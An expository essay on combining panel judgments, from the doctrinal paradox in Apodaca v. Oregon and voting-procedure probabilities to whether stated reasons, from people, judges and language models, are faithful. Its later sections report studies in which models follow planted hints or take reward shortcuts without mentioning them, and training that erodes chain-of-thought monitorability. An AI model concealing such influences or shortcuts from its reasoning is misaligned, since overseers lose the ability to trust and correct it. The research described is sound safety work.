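*Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972) shows how a court can reach a result by combining reasons that contradict each other. Oregon juries had convicted three defendants of serious crimes by votes of 11–1, 11–1 and 10–2, and the defendants argued that the Constitution required unanimity. Their claim depended on two points. The first was that the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees a jury trial, requires a unanimous verdict. The second was that the amendment imposes the same requirements on state trials as on federal ones.

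| Justices | Does the amendment require unanimity? | Does it apply equally to the states? | Should the convictions stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Burger, Blackmun and Rehnquist | No | Yes | Yes |
| Powell | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stewart, Douglas, Brennan and Marshall | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Total** | **Yes, 5–4** | **Yes, 8–1** | **Yes, 5–4** |

A majority of the justices answered yes on each issue, and those two answers together would have required Oregon's juries to be unanimous. But the Court upheld the convictions, an instance of a general paradox in combining votes. The five justices who voted to uphold them disagreed with each other on both issues, so at least one of them must have been wrong about each. The result could still have been right, because a correct "no" on either issue would have been enough to support it.

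Varsava describes how later courts treated Powell's opinion as controlling. Powell would have allowed non-unanimous verdicts only in state trials, while the plurality would have allowed them in federal trials too, so his opinion gave the narrower ground for the result. The law for the next 48 years therefore depended on a view of the states' obligations that the other eight justices had rejected.

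In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Court held by 6–3 that state juries must be unanimous to convict a defendant of a serious offence. Varsava counts five views among the justices on what to do with *Apodaca*. Gorsuch, Ginsburg and Breyer said that it had never been a binding precedent, because no majority had agreed on its reasoning. Sotomayor and Kavanaugh said that it was binding and that the Court should overrule it, though they gave different reasons. Thomas accepted it as a precedent but saw no duty to follow it. He would discard any precedent that is "demonstrably erroneous", according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Justices Spar Over Precedent*. The three dissenters, Alito, Roberts and Kagan, would have kept *Apodaca*.

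On Varsava's reading, all nine justices seemed to regard *Apodaca* as problematic, including the three who voted to keep it. If two of the other six had valued stability as highly, the decision would have survived, and a researcher who used overruling to identify unsound decisions would have counted it as sound. Even the actual outcome is awkward to code. Spriggs and Hansford, for example, counted a decision as overruled only if the later majority or plurality opinion explicitly said so, but three of the six justices who rejected *Apodaca* said there was no precedent to overrule.

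This history is only weak evidence that disagreement about reasons predicts error. The 5–4 vote alone was reason to suspect that the decision was fragile. An entirely different group of justices decided *Ramos*, and a majority of them gave weight to the racist origins of the state laws, a separate issue from the contradiction in the 1972 opinions. Writers discuss *Apodaca* partly because the Court eventually abandoned it, and one case chosen that way can't show a pattern. *Ramos* would also fail a test based on agreement about reasons, because the six justices who corrected the earlier result disagreed about why they were free to do so.

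To find out whether such contradictions usually indicate a problem with the decision, researchers would need a list of every decision in which the majorities on the separate issues implied the opposite result. They could then compare how long those decisions lasted with how long other decisions lasted that came from the same period, had the same vote margin and concerned similar questions. The comparison would still measure durability rather than correctness, but it would separate incompatible reasons from concurrences like the one in *Alston*.

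## Voting on the reasons or on the verdict

The justices' votes in *Apodaca* are an example of what the law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager call the *doctrinal paradox*. Their work on it grew out of *Unpacking the Court* (1986), which separates judgments from preferences on the ground that only judgments can be right or wrong. In *The Many as One* (2004), they illustrate the paradox with three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

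| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each judge's verdict follows from that judge's own answers, but the majority's verdict contradicts the majority's answers. Under the *premise-based procedure*, the court votes on the two issues and derives the verdict from the results, so the defendant is liable. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, the court counts only the three verdicts, and the defendant wins 2–1. A panel of doctors or language models faces the same choice whenever its question is split into sub-questions that determine the answer.

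Kornhauser and Sager argued in *The One and the Many* (1993) that neither voting on the reasons nor voting on the verdict is always better. They suggested that judges discuss matters such as whether the issues are independent and how serious the consequences are, then hold a "metavote" on which procedure to use.

### Two standards of success

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, asked which procedure is more likely to reach the truth. Their shorter paper *Democracy and Argument* gives the calculations, using a university department that grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. The model makes these assumptions:

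- The panel has an odd number of members.
- Each member judges each premise correctly with the same probability p, whether the premise is true or false.
- A member's mistake on one premise makes no other mistake more likely, either by that member or by anyone else.
- Each premise is true with probability q, independently of the other.

Suppose that there are three members, p is 0.7 and q is 0.5. As in Condorcet's jury theorem, the chance that a majority is right about one premise is

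M = 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

One standard of success is being right for the right reasons, which means judging both premises correctly. The premise-based procedure meets it with probability M² = 0.784², or 0.615. For the conclusion-based procedure, Bovens and Rabinowicz require a majority of members who are each right about both premises. One member is right about both with probability 0.7² = 0.49, so the chance of such a majority is

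0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 = 0.485.

The premise-based procedure always does at least as well by this standard, because if most members are right about both premises, then most are right about each one. The reverse doesn't hold. If the contract in the example was valid and the defendant did break it, the court is right on each issue by 2–1, but only Judge X is right on both. The chance that one member is right about both premises, another only about the first, and the third only about the second is 6 × 0.49 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.130, which is the whole difference between 0.615 and 0.485.

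The other standard requires only a correct verdict, whatever the reasons behind it. A panel can meet this standard more easily when the conclusion is false, because it can correctly reject the conclusion even if it misjudges a premise. The calculation therefore has to treat each possible state of the facts separately.

| The facts | How often | Premise-based verdict is right | Conclusion-based verdict is right |
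|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 25% | 0.784² = 0.615 | 0.485 |
| Exactly one true | 50% | 1 − 0.216 × 0.784 = 0.831 | 0.886 |
| Neither true | 25% | 1 − 0.216² = 0.953 | 0.977 |
| **Average** | | **0.807** | **0.809** |

When exactly one premise is true, the premise-based verdict is wrong only if the majority accepts both the false premise (probability 0.216) and the true one (0.784). A single member accepts both with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and so votes correctly on the conclusion with probability 0.79. A majority of three is then right with probability 0.79³ + 3 × 0.79² × 0.21 = 0.886. When neither premise is true, a member votes correctly with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and the majority is right with probability 0.977.

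The conclusion-based procedure does very slightly better, but in 40% of the cases where its verdict is correct, no majority of members judged both premises correctly. For the premise-based procedure, 24% of correct verdicts rest on a mistaken judgment about at least one premise.

The procedures also make different kinds of error. If most members accept the conclusion, most also accept each premise. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that the premise-based procedure therefore accepts every conclusion that the conclusion-based one does. It also accepts some others, so it misses fewer true conclusions but accepts more false ones. A panel deciding whether to convict someone might so prefer the conclusion-based procedure, while one screening for a dangerous but treatable disease might prefer the premise-based one.

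### When the balance tips

Bovens and Rabinowicz found that the conclusion-based procedure gives more correct verdicts mainly when panels are small, members are not very competent and the conclusion is rarely true. Changing one number at a time in the example shows the effects of panel size and q.

| Members | Chance that each premise is true | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
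| 3 | 0.5 | 0.807 | 0.809 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.697 | 0.633 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.906 | 0.857 |

The second row makes both procedures look better than they are. With q at 0.2, the conclusion is true only 4% of the time, so a panel that always rejected it would be right 96% of the time.

The problem in the last row gets worse as panels grow. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) notes that the conclusion-based procedure is just Condorcet's vote on a single question. When both premises are true, a member votes correctly on that question with probability 0.49, just below the one half that the jury theorem requires. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) proves that if p is between 0.5 and √0.5 (about 0.707), a large enough panel will almost certainly reject a true conclusion under this procedure. The premise-based procedure will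 almost certainly accept it.

The paradox then becomes common. In one of List's scenarios, 49% of members are expected to accept both premises, 20% only the first, 20% only the second and 11% neither. The chance of a paradox rises from 12% with three members to 58% with 101.

### Better rules than either

The two procedures score nearly the same, 0.807 and 0.809, because they rarely disagree and are about equally accurate when they do. With three members, they disagree only when the votes follow the pattern of Judges X, Y and Z, which happens 6.6% of the time in the example. In that pattern, each premise wins 2–1. One yes and one no cancel out, leaving a single vote that is 70% reliable, so each premise is 70% likely to be true. Both are true with probability 0.49, so rejecting the conclusion is right in 51% of these cases.

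This suggests taking the size of each majority into account. In *Voting procedures for complex collective decisions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2004) studied a "sophisticated" premise-based procedure that does so. In the example, the best rule accepts the conclusion only if both premises win and at least one wins unanimously. It is right 80.9% of the time, less than a tenth of a percentage point more often than the conclusion-based procedure. For a panel this small, choosing more accurate members would help far more than choosing a better rule.

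Alabert, Farré and Montes (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules for the Discursive Dilemma*, searched for the best rule in general. They score each rule by

w × (chance of accepting a false conclusion) + (1 − w) × (chance of rejecting a true one),

where w expresses how much worse the first error is. For false conclusions they use the hardest case, in which exactly one premise is false. If both errors matter equally, the premise-based procedure is the best possible rule for a panel of any size as long as p is at least 2/3. If accepting a false conclusion is four times as harmful as rejecting a true one, p must be at least 0.8. Below that, narrow majorities on both premises are too weak to justify accepting the conclusion.

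The conclusion-based procedure is never the best rule by this measure, because it can reach different verdicts from the same evidence. Suppose two members accept both premises and the third accepts neither. Each premise wins 2–1, and the panel accepts the conclusion. In the contract case, each premise also wins 2–1, but the panel rejects the conclusion. If votes on the two premises are independent, it doesn't matter which member cast which vote, so the two cases provide the same evidence.

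When p is below 2/3, the best rule can look odd because it can accept a conclusion when a majority rejects one of the premises. Suppose p is 0.6, both errors matter equally, and all three members accept the first premise but only one accepts the second. Alabert and colleagues' rule then accepts the conclusion. The unanimous vote is good evidence that the first premise is true, while a 2–1 vote by such weak judges is only slight evidence that the second is false.

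Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, returned to the stricter standard of getting every premise right. They objected that the comparison behind 0.615 and 0.485 was unfair because it counts the conclusion-based panel as wrong whenever no single set of answers has a majority. Their alternative lets the panel adopt the most popular complete set of answers, with the first member's set breaking ties. In the example, this raises 0.485 to 0.565, so more than half of the premise-based procedure's lead came from counting panels without a majority as wrong.

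Hartmann and Sprenger prove that when p is above 0.5, the premise-based procedure still gets the whole situation right more often than any other *unbiased* procedure, meaning one that treats a premise and its negation alike. Their proof starts with the case in which every combination of true and false premises is equally likely. In that case, the votes best support the combination that follows the majority on each premise. They also show that an unbiased procedure is equally accurate whatever the prior probabilities of the combinations, so the result holds in general. They add that the gains are often small, and that a public body may find it hard to adopt a set of answers that few of its members hold.

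### Members who adjust their votes

All these results assume that members accept the conclusion exactly when they accept both premises. Kornhauser and Sager point out that a careful member might accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. Someone who is 70% sure of each of two independent claims should be only 49% sure that both are true, and so should vote against the conclusion. In one of their examples, this reasoning changes the vote against a policy from 2–1 to 3–0, while the votes on the premises still favour it.

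In *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (2012), de Clippel and Eliaz study members who all want the correct decision and vote in whatever way best serves it, given how others are likely to vote. Voting on the premises is then never worse than voting on the conclusion, because members can express a vote on the conclusion through their premise votes, accepting a combination that implies "yes" when they want the conclusion and one that implies "no" when they don't. Sometimes voting on the premises is better. In an example with three members and a conclusion that needs two of three premises, honest voting on the premises leads to the wrong decision 12.5% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the best way of voting on the conclusion.

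In large groups the advantage almost always becomes negligible. List's result differs because his members vote honestly, while these members adjust their votes to compensate for the procedure's weakness. When p is 0.7, about 49% of honest members accept the conclusion if both premises are true, 21% if one is true and 9% if neither is. These shares are easy to tell apart in a large group, but all three are below the 50% cutoff. If members who accept only one premise voted "yes" one time in ten, the first figure would rise to 53% and the others would stay below 27%, so a majority vote would work.

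People running many samples of a language model could get the same benefit by lowering the cutoff to a third. They would have to choose the cutoff using questions with known answers, because the right value depends on p and on how strongly the samples' errors are correlated.

### What breaks the result

**Dependent voters.** Nine independent members with p at 0.7 would get both premises right 81% of the time under the premise-based procedure. If all nine always made the same mistakes, they would get both right 49% of the time, like a single member, and the two procedures would never disagree. Kohli's nine language models carried about as much information as two independent voters, so a real panel of models could easily score closer to 49% than to 81%. Alabert and colleagues explain that finding the best rule for dependent voters requires knowing the probability of every combination of votes,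 which few panels could estimate.

A different kind of dependence, between a member's judgments on the two premises, makes a panel more accurate. It can arise when both premises draw on the same knowledge. List considers the extreme case, in which each member is either right about both premises or wrong about both. The two procedures then always agree, and three members with p at 0.7 get both premises right 78% of the time instead of 61%. The premise-based procedure therefore has the greatest advantage when the premises call for unrelated knowledge.

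*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that a group can become almost infallible on every issue as it grows, but only if its members are competent on every issue. If members are right about a premise less than half the time, adding members makes the premise-based procedure more likely to get that premise wrong, however well they judge the others. Hartmann and Sprenger's result also fails when p is below 0.5. It is better to look up such a premise or ask a specialist than to vote on it.

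Members can also be better at judging the conclusion than the premises. Kornhauser and Sager mention judgments that a person bases on experience and can't fully defend. The same may be true of the language models' recommendation of atropine. They agreed on the treatment, but a vote on how the drug works would have produced three answers with one vote each.

The atropine vote would also have been pointless because a doctor can know that the drug works without knowing the mechanism. The theory requires a set of premises that settles the conclusion and that every member accepts as the right one. Courts often get such a set from legal doctrine, but free-text rationales don't come with one, and two people may divide the same question differently.

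Voting on an agreed list of reasons can give different results depending on how finely the reasons are divided. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe the general problem, and an invented hiring panel illustrates it. A job requires a degree in physics or chemistry and a knowledge of French or German. From an incomplete file, one member concludes that the applicant has physics and French, another that the applicant has chemistry and German, and the third that the applicant has none of the four. If the panel votes on each qualification separately, all four lose 2–1 and it rejects the applicant. If it votes on "a suitable degree" and "a suitable language", both win 2–1 and it hires the applicant. Under the conclusion-based procedure, members vote only on whether to hire, so the result is 2–1 for hiring however finely the reasons are divided.

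Kornhauser and Sager add that people are not always surer of the more basic claim. In one of their examples, two of three groups want to ease restrictions on abortion, one citing equality and the other autonomy. Neither principle has majority support, but members of both groups may be more confident that the restrictions are unjust than that the principle they cite is correct.

A member who cares about the verdict can vote strategically by misreporting a premise. Judge Z accepted that the contract was valid but found no breach. Under the premise-based procedure, the court will still hold the defendant liable. If Judge Z falsely votes that there was no valid contract, that issue fails 2–1 and the defendant wins. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that the conclusion-based procedure offers no such opportunity, since Judge Z is already voting for the preferred verdict. But that procedure hides members'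 reasoning, so no one may notice if a member of a tenure committee ignores teaching altogether.

### Unanimous verdicts

These theorems compare ways of reaching a decision by calculating what follows from an assumed accuracy, so they can't show whether real panels that agree on their reasons make fewer errors. But the model yields a testable prediction about unanimous verdicts.

The procedures can disagree about a unanimous verdict when there are three premises, but not when there are two. In an example of List's, a conclusion needs all three premises, and each of three members rejects a different one. The members unanimously vote "no" on the conclusion, but they accept each premise 2–1. Suppose again that p is 0.7 and each premise is true half the time.

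| How three members reach a unanimous "no" | Chance that "no" is right |
|---|---|
| Before anyone votes | 87.5% |
| All reject the same premise and accept the other two | 94% |
| Each rejects a different premise and accepts the other two | 66% |

In the last row, the panel's "no" is less likely to be right than it was before the vote, because the members' answers on balance support every premise. But the premise-based procedure would do worse, because it would accept the conclusion, which has only a 34% chance of being true. It makes sense to check the premises before relying on either verdict.

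The 94% figure holds only if errors are independent, so a shared misconception would lower it. None of these studies tests the prediction against verdicts known to be right or wrong. A test would need each member's answer on every premise as well as the usual rationale. If one member writes only "the first condition fails" and another writes only "the second condition fails", their rationales seem compatible, since the conditions could both fail. The conflict appears only when each also reports accepting the condition that the other rejects.

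## Checking whether stated reasons are the real ones

Comparing rationales works best when panel members report the reasons that actually led to their answers, but they may not. A judge can settle on a verdict and look for legal grounds afterwards, and a language model can produce an explanation for almost any answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls written reasoning *faithful* when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer.

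Unfaithful reasons can weaken the error signal even when they sound sensible. In the earlier example, reasons matched for 80% of right unanimous answers and 50% of wrong ones. Suppose panels make up half of their reasons for wrong answers after choosing the answer, and these reasons match 80% of the time because members tend to give the same standard justification. Reasons then match for 65% of wrong answers (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80%).

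| Reasons for wrong answers | How often they match | Error rate if reasons match | Error rate if they differ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None composed afterwards | 50% | 8.8% | 27.9% | 0.65 |
| Half composed afterwards | 65% | 11.2% | 21.3% | 0.575 |
| All composed afterwards | 80% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 0.50 |

If half of the stated reasons are made up after the answer is chosen, the gap in reason agreement between right and wrong answers shrinks from 30 points to 15. A researcher would then need about four times as many known errors to detect it.

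### Unfaithful reasons and mistaken ones

A reason can be faithful and still be wrong. In the earlier pneumonia case, all eight samples gave the same reason, and it may well have led them to the wrong answer. The table uses possible accounts of how a model reached its answer to show the difference between an unfaithful reason and a wrong one.

| | Sound reason | Unsound reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model recalls that atropine blocks M2 receptors and works out that it will speed the heart. | The model picks the most common cause of pneumonia because it overlooks the patient's week in hospital. |
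| **Unfaithful** | The model recalls only that atropine is the usual treatment, then adds the correct mechanism. | The model recalls only that atropine is the usual treatment, then adds a false mechanism. |

A reader who knows the subject can spot an unsound reason but will find it much harder to spot an unfaithful one from the text alone, because a model that used the M2 mechanism to reach its answer and a model that added the mechanism afterward could write exactly the same words.

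Whether a stated reason is the real one matters less when the reason is enough to prove the answer. A valid mathematical proof establishes its conclusion however the model found it. But a diagnosis can be wrong even when the model gives a plausible account of the patient's symptoms, so it helps to know whether that account played any part in producing the answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't observe a model's real reasons directly, so they change something and check whether the answer and the written reasoning respond as they should. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for such tests. The written reasoning should determine the answer, it should include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing the reasoning should change the answer.

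Researchers can plant a hint to test whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to one of the options, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would include the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Misleading cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported the answer the cue favoured, only one mentioned the cue.

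Models that reason at length before answering mention more of the hints they use, but they still leave out most of them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. They also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following a planted clue to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the clue on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

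When a model doesn't mention a hint that changed its answer, its stated reasoning is incomplete, but the reasons it did give may also have influenced the answer. The test covers only questions on which a hint changed the answer, so a 25% rate of mentioning hints doesn't mean that 75% of all rationales are unfaithful.

Panels are particularly vulnerable to hints because every member usually receives the same prompt. If a doctor asks several models about a patient and mentions a suspected diagnosis, they may all adopt it and then justify it from the symptoms. Their answers and stated reasons would match because of the doctor's suggestion, and the reasons might not mention it. Asking again without the suspected diagnosis would show how much of the agreement depended on it.

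### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

Another kind of test changes the reasoning itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short and made it answer immediately. In other trials, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the written reasoning probably didn't produce it.

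Written reasoning changed the answer on more than 60% of questions in a set of algebra problems, but on fewer than 10% in three of the eight sets tested. On most tasks, larger models depended on their written reasoning less than smaller ones did, presumably because they could answer more of the questions without it.

These tests can be hard to interpret. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) inserted a plain statement of a wrong answer at the start, middle or end of a model's reasoning. Qwen3-8B kept its original answer 92.8% of the time on competition maths, 95.9% on GPQA Diamond and 96.2% on medical calculations. Ai and colleagues treat this stability as a strength, because a careful reasoner should ignore an unsupported claim. By Lanham and colleagues' logic, the same result could equally mean that the model wasn't relying on the text.

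Qwen3-8B kept its answer 94.0% of the time on that year's competition problems when a whole block of its reasoning was replaced with a faulty one from another attempt. This doesn't establish whether its stated reasons are the real ones, because it could have recovered the answer from the sound reasoning around the replaced block. A test that also removed the surrounding steps would help show whether the model checks the text carefully or ignores it.

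Other evidence suggests that much written reasoning comes after the decision. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares the point at which a model's internal activity settles on an answer with the point at which the answer appears in the text. Across nine open models, in the most common mismatch, the model kept writing out reasoning after it had settled on an answer. The method detects only when the model settles on an answer, so it can't show whether the later text gives a false account of the earlier computation.

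In a more extreme case, the written reasoning has no logical connection to the problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on grade-school maths problems, each paired with reasoning from an unrelated problem. The models solved 82% of problems like those in their training, although none of the reasoning they wrote was valid. Comparing rationales across a panel of such models would reveal almost nothing about how they reached their answers.

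### Changing a feature that should not matter

Turpin and colleagues also gave models a few worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but explained the choice by referring to the question's content. The position of the correct option in earlier examples is irrelevant to a new question, so if it changes the answer, the explanation has left out something that influenced the model.

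In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test without planting a cue. They asked models whether one item was, say, larger than another, then swapped the items and asked again. A model that answers yes both times has contradicted itself. If it does so consistently, with a plausible argument for each yes, it has probably fitted the arguments to the answers. They found this pattern in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

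A test can also change a feature that should matter. *Position* (2026) describes rewriting a question to change the factors that a model's reasoning identified as decisive. Suppose a model attributes the pneumonia to *Staphylococcus aureus* and gives the patient's week in hospital as the decisive reason. If the patient instead falls ill at home and the model still gives the same answer, the hospital stay probably didn't decide it. The test suits panels whose reasons match, because one altered question can check the reason all the members gave. It can mislead when an answer has two sufficient reasons, because removing one would leave the answer unchanged even if the model had used both.

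### Why no single rate applies

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not mention 75% of the hints it used, but it almost never justified contradictory answers to a swapped question. The same model can therefore look mostly unfaithful or almost completely faithful, depending on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes from earlier work that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. The opening example assumes that panels compose half of their reasons for wrong answers. That figure is therefore only an illustration, and no published rate can replace it.

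Faithfulness needs to be measured separately for right and wrong answers, not just averaged over all of them, because the effect on the error signal depends on both rates. Some studies measure faithfulness only on questions that the model answers correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows that this selection biases the overall measure. If a model is right 80% of the time, and its reasoning is faithful for 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the overall rate is 82%. A study of right answers alone would report 90% and miss the lower rate for wrong answers.

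*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares faithfulness with uncertainty and correctness. When a model's answers varied more, its final step to the answer tended to be less faithful, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. Unanimous answers may therefore come with more faithful reasons than divided ones, at least for that last step. The relation was much weaker for steps further from the answer, and sometimes reversed.

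Correctness was not consistently related to the faithfulness of that step or of the reasoning as a whole. A faithfulness test alone is therefore unlikely to work as an error signal. A model can reason faithfully from a misconception, as may have happened in the pneumonia samples, or invent an explanation for a correct answer.

### Training can change what models write

A model's written reasons can become less faithful during training even if its developers don't change what they ask it to do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts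 in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline in mentions, though the evidence comes from a small experiment that did not contribute to any released model. The penalized model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. The omitted shortcuts are a problem for comparing rationales, because if several copies of such a model take the same shortcut and leave it out, their remaining reasons could match closely.

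*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that rewards that fail to capture what developers want can make written reasoning less informative. It lists other suspected causes, including pressure from systems that monitor the reasoning and accidental use of the reasoning in grading.

Broader changes in how developers build models may have a similar effect. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two indirect measures of how informative written reasoning is: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Better text prediction in the first stage of training and some changes in architecture let models do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase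 models' control over their reasoning.

Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence that models which predict text better can do more without writing their reasoning down. A model that can solve a problem this way may still write a faithful rationale, but its answer no longer depends on doing so.

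Developers may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Earlier training had made the reasoning of three models less informative, and the extra stage made it easier to monitor in all three. In models without such damage, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. This training would bring reasons and answers closer together whether the answers were right or wrong, so a separate test would be needed to show how it affects the use of agreement to detect errors.

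### People's stated reasons

People also give reasons that did not drive their choices. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers asked.

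Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with shared ideas about what usually causes such behaviour. As evidence, they noted that people who only read a description of an experiment tended to predict the same reasons that the participants had given. If this is right, panel members could give matching reasons because they share a culture or profession, even when something else decided their answers. It would then be quite realistic to assume that people's composed reasons match 80% of the time.

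In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed how readily people explain choices they never made. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they justified the wrong photograph, sometimes by naming features, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not have.

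The researchers compared these explanations with explanations of real choices and found no clear difference in how specific, emotional or certain they were. This effect, known as *choice blindness*, is a reason not to judge a rationale's faithfulness by how convincing it sounds. But choosing between two faces has no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether people find wrong answers harder to justify than right ones.

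The timing of the question may also matter. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report what they are attending to during a task more accurately than they can later explain the causes of their behaviour. This favours asking human raters for evidence while they work, as Kutlu and colleagues did when they had workers quote passages from web pages. Even so, a worker may have found the passage after deciding, so a quotation does not establish the reason for the decision.

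### Judges' written reasons

Judges have training and a professional duty to give reasons, but their opinions can also leave out what influenced them. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges the documents of an appeal from an international criminal tribunal. The researchers varied whether an earlier case favoured the defendant and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The defendant's character strongly affected the decisions even though it was legally irrelevant, while the precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

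This experiment is similar to the planted-hint test for language models. The judges' opinions agreed about the kind of reason that matters, but the experiment found no sign that this reason affected the outcome. With only 32 judges, it could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent.

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2021) found similar results for precedent in a larger experiment, in which 299 judges from seven countries considered a similar appeal. The effect of precedent was barely detectable, and its estimated size was smaller than those of irrelevant facts about the defendant and an arbitrary starting point for the sentence. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) also used experiments with real judges, to study how judges use legal arguments to justify decisions that irrelevant factors have influenced.

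These experiments tested individual judges working briefly on an unfamiliar case. Supreme Court justices exchange drafts and respond to objections, which might bring their stated reasons closer to their real ones or only improve the writing. Still, the experiments make it less safe to infer that justices who join the same opinion voted for the same reason. Some of the concurrences that researchers count may reflect different ways of defending a result that the justices favoured on other grounds.

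### Right answers with faulty reasoning

If right answers often come with faulty reasons, those reasons may not match even when the answers are right, which makes a mismatch a weaker sign of error. Ai and colleagues measured how often right answers come with faulty reasons. They had a language model check whether each step of a solution followed and whether the reasoning supported the answer. A human reviewer agreed with its verdicts on 94.6% of 400 solutions (kappa 0.89). The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on.

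| Questions | Answers that were right | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME) | 67.4% | 4.3% |
| Medical calculations (MedCalc) | 43.8% | 6.2% |
| Finding facts in long texts (RULER) | 78.9% | 13.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 57.7% | 42.3% |

GPQA Diamond is multiple choice, so a model can pick the right option by guessing or by eliminating others on poor grounds. Guessing rarely works on competition maths problems because they have too many possible answers, but a right answer can still come with faulty reasoning. In 36 such cases, the most common fault was a missing link between steps (78%), and 58% of the solutions seemed to start from the answer and build a justification around it.

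An invented example shows how faulty reasons behind right answers make agreement on reasons a weaker signal of correctness. Suppose a panel's reasons match for 90% of right answers with sound reasons, 50% of right answers with faulty reasons, and 50% of wrong answers. If 6.2% of right answers have faulty reasons, reasons match for 88% of right answers overall, and the AUROC is 0.69. If 42.3% do, the match rate falls to 73% and the AUROC to 0.62. Agreement on reasons may therefore be a weaker signal on multiple-choice questions, which most studies of unanimous errors have used.

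The proportion of right answers with invalid reasoning also rises with difficulty. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, nearly all right answers to familiar kinds of problem had valid reasoning, but 31.6% of right answers to the hardest problems did not. According to the paper, invalid written reasoning doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and its experiments did not measure faithfulness.

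A panel's user could have another model check the rationales, but models differ widely in how well they detect flawed reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on maths solutions that had a correct or logically valid final answer but flawed reasoning. They created the flaws by removing a premise, shuffling the steps, deleting a step or replacing the argument with a circular one. Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, recognised 83.4% of these solutions as flawed. GPT-5 recognised 51.6%, and the older o1 only 25.2%, although every model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems.

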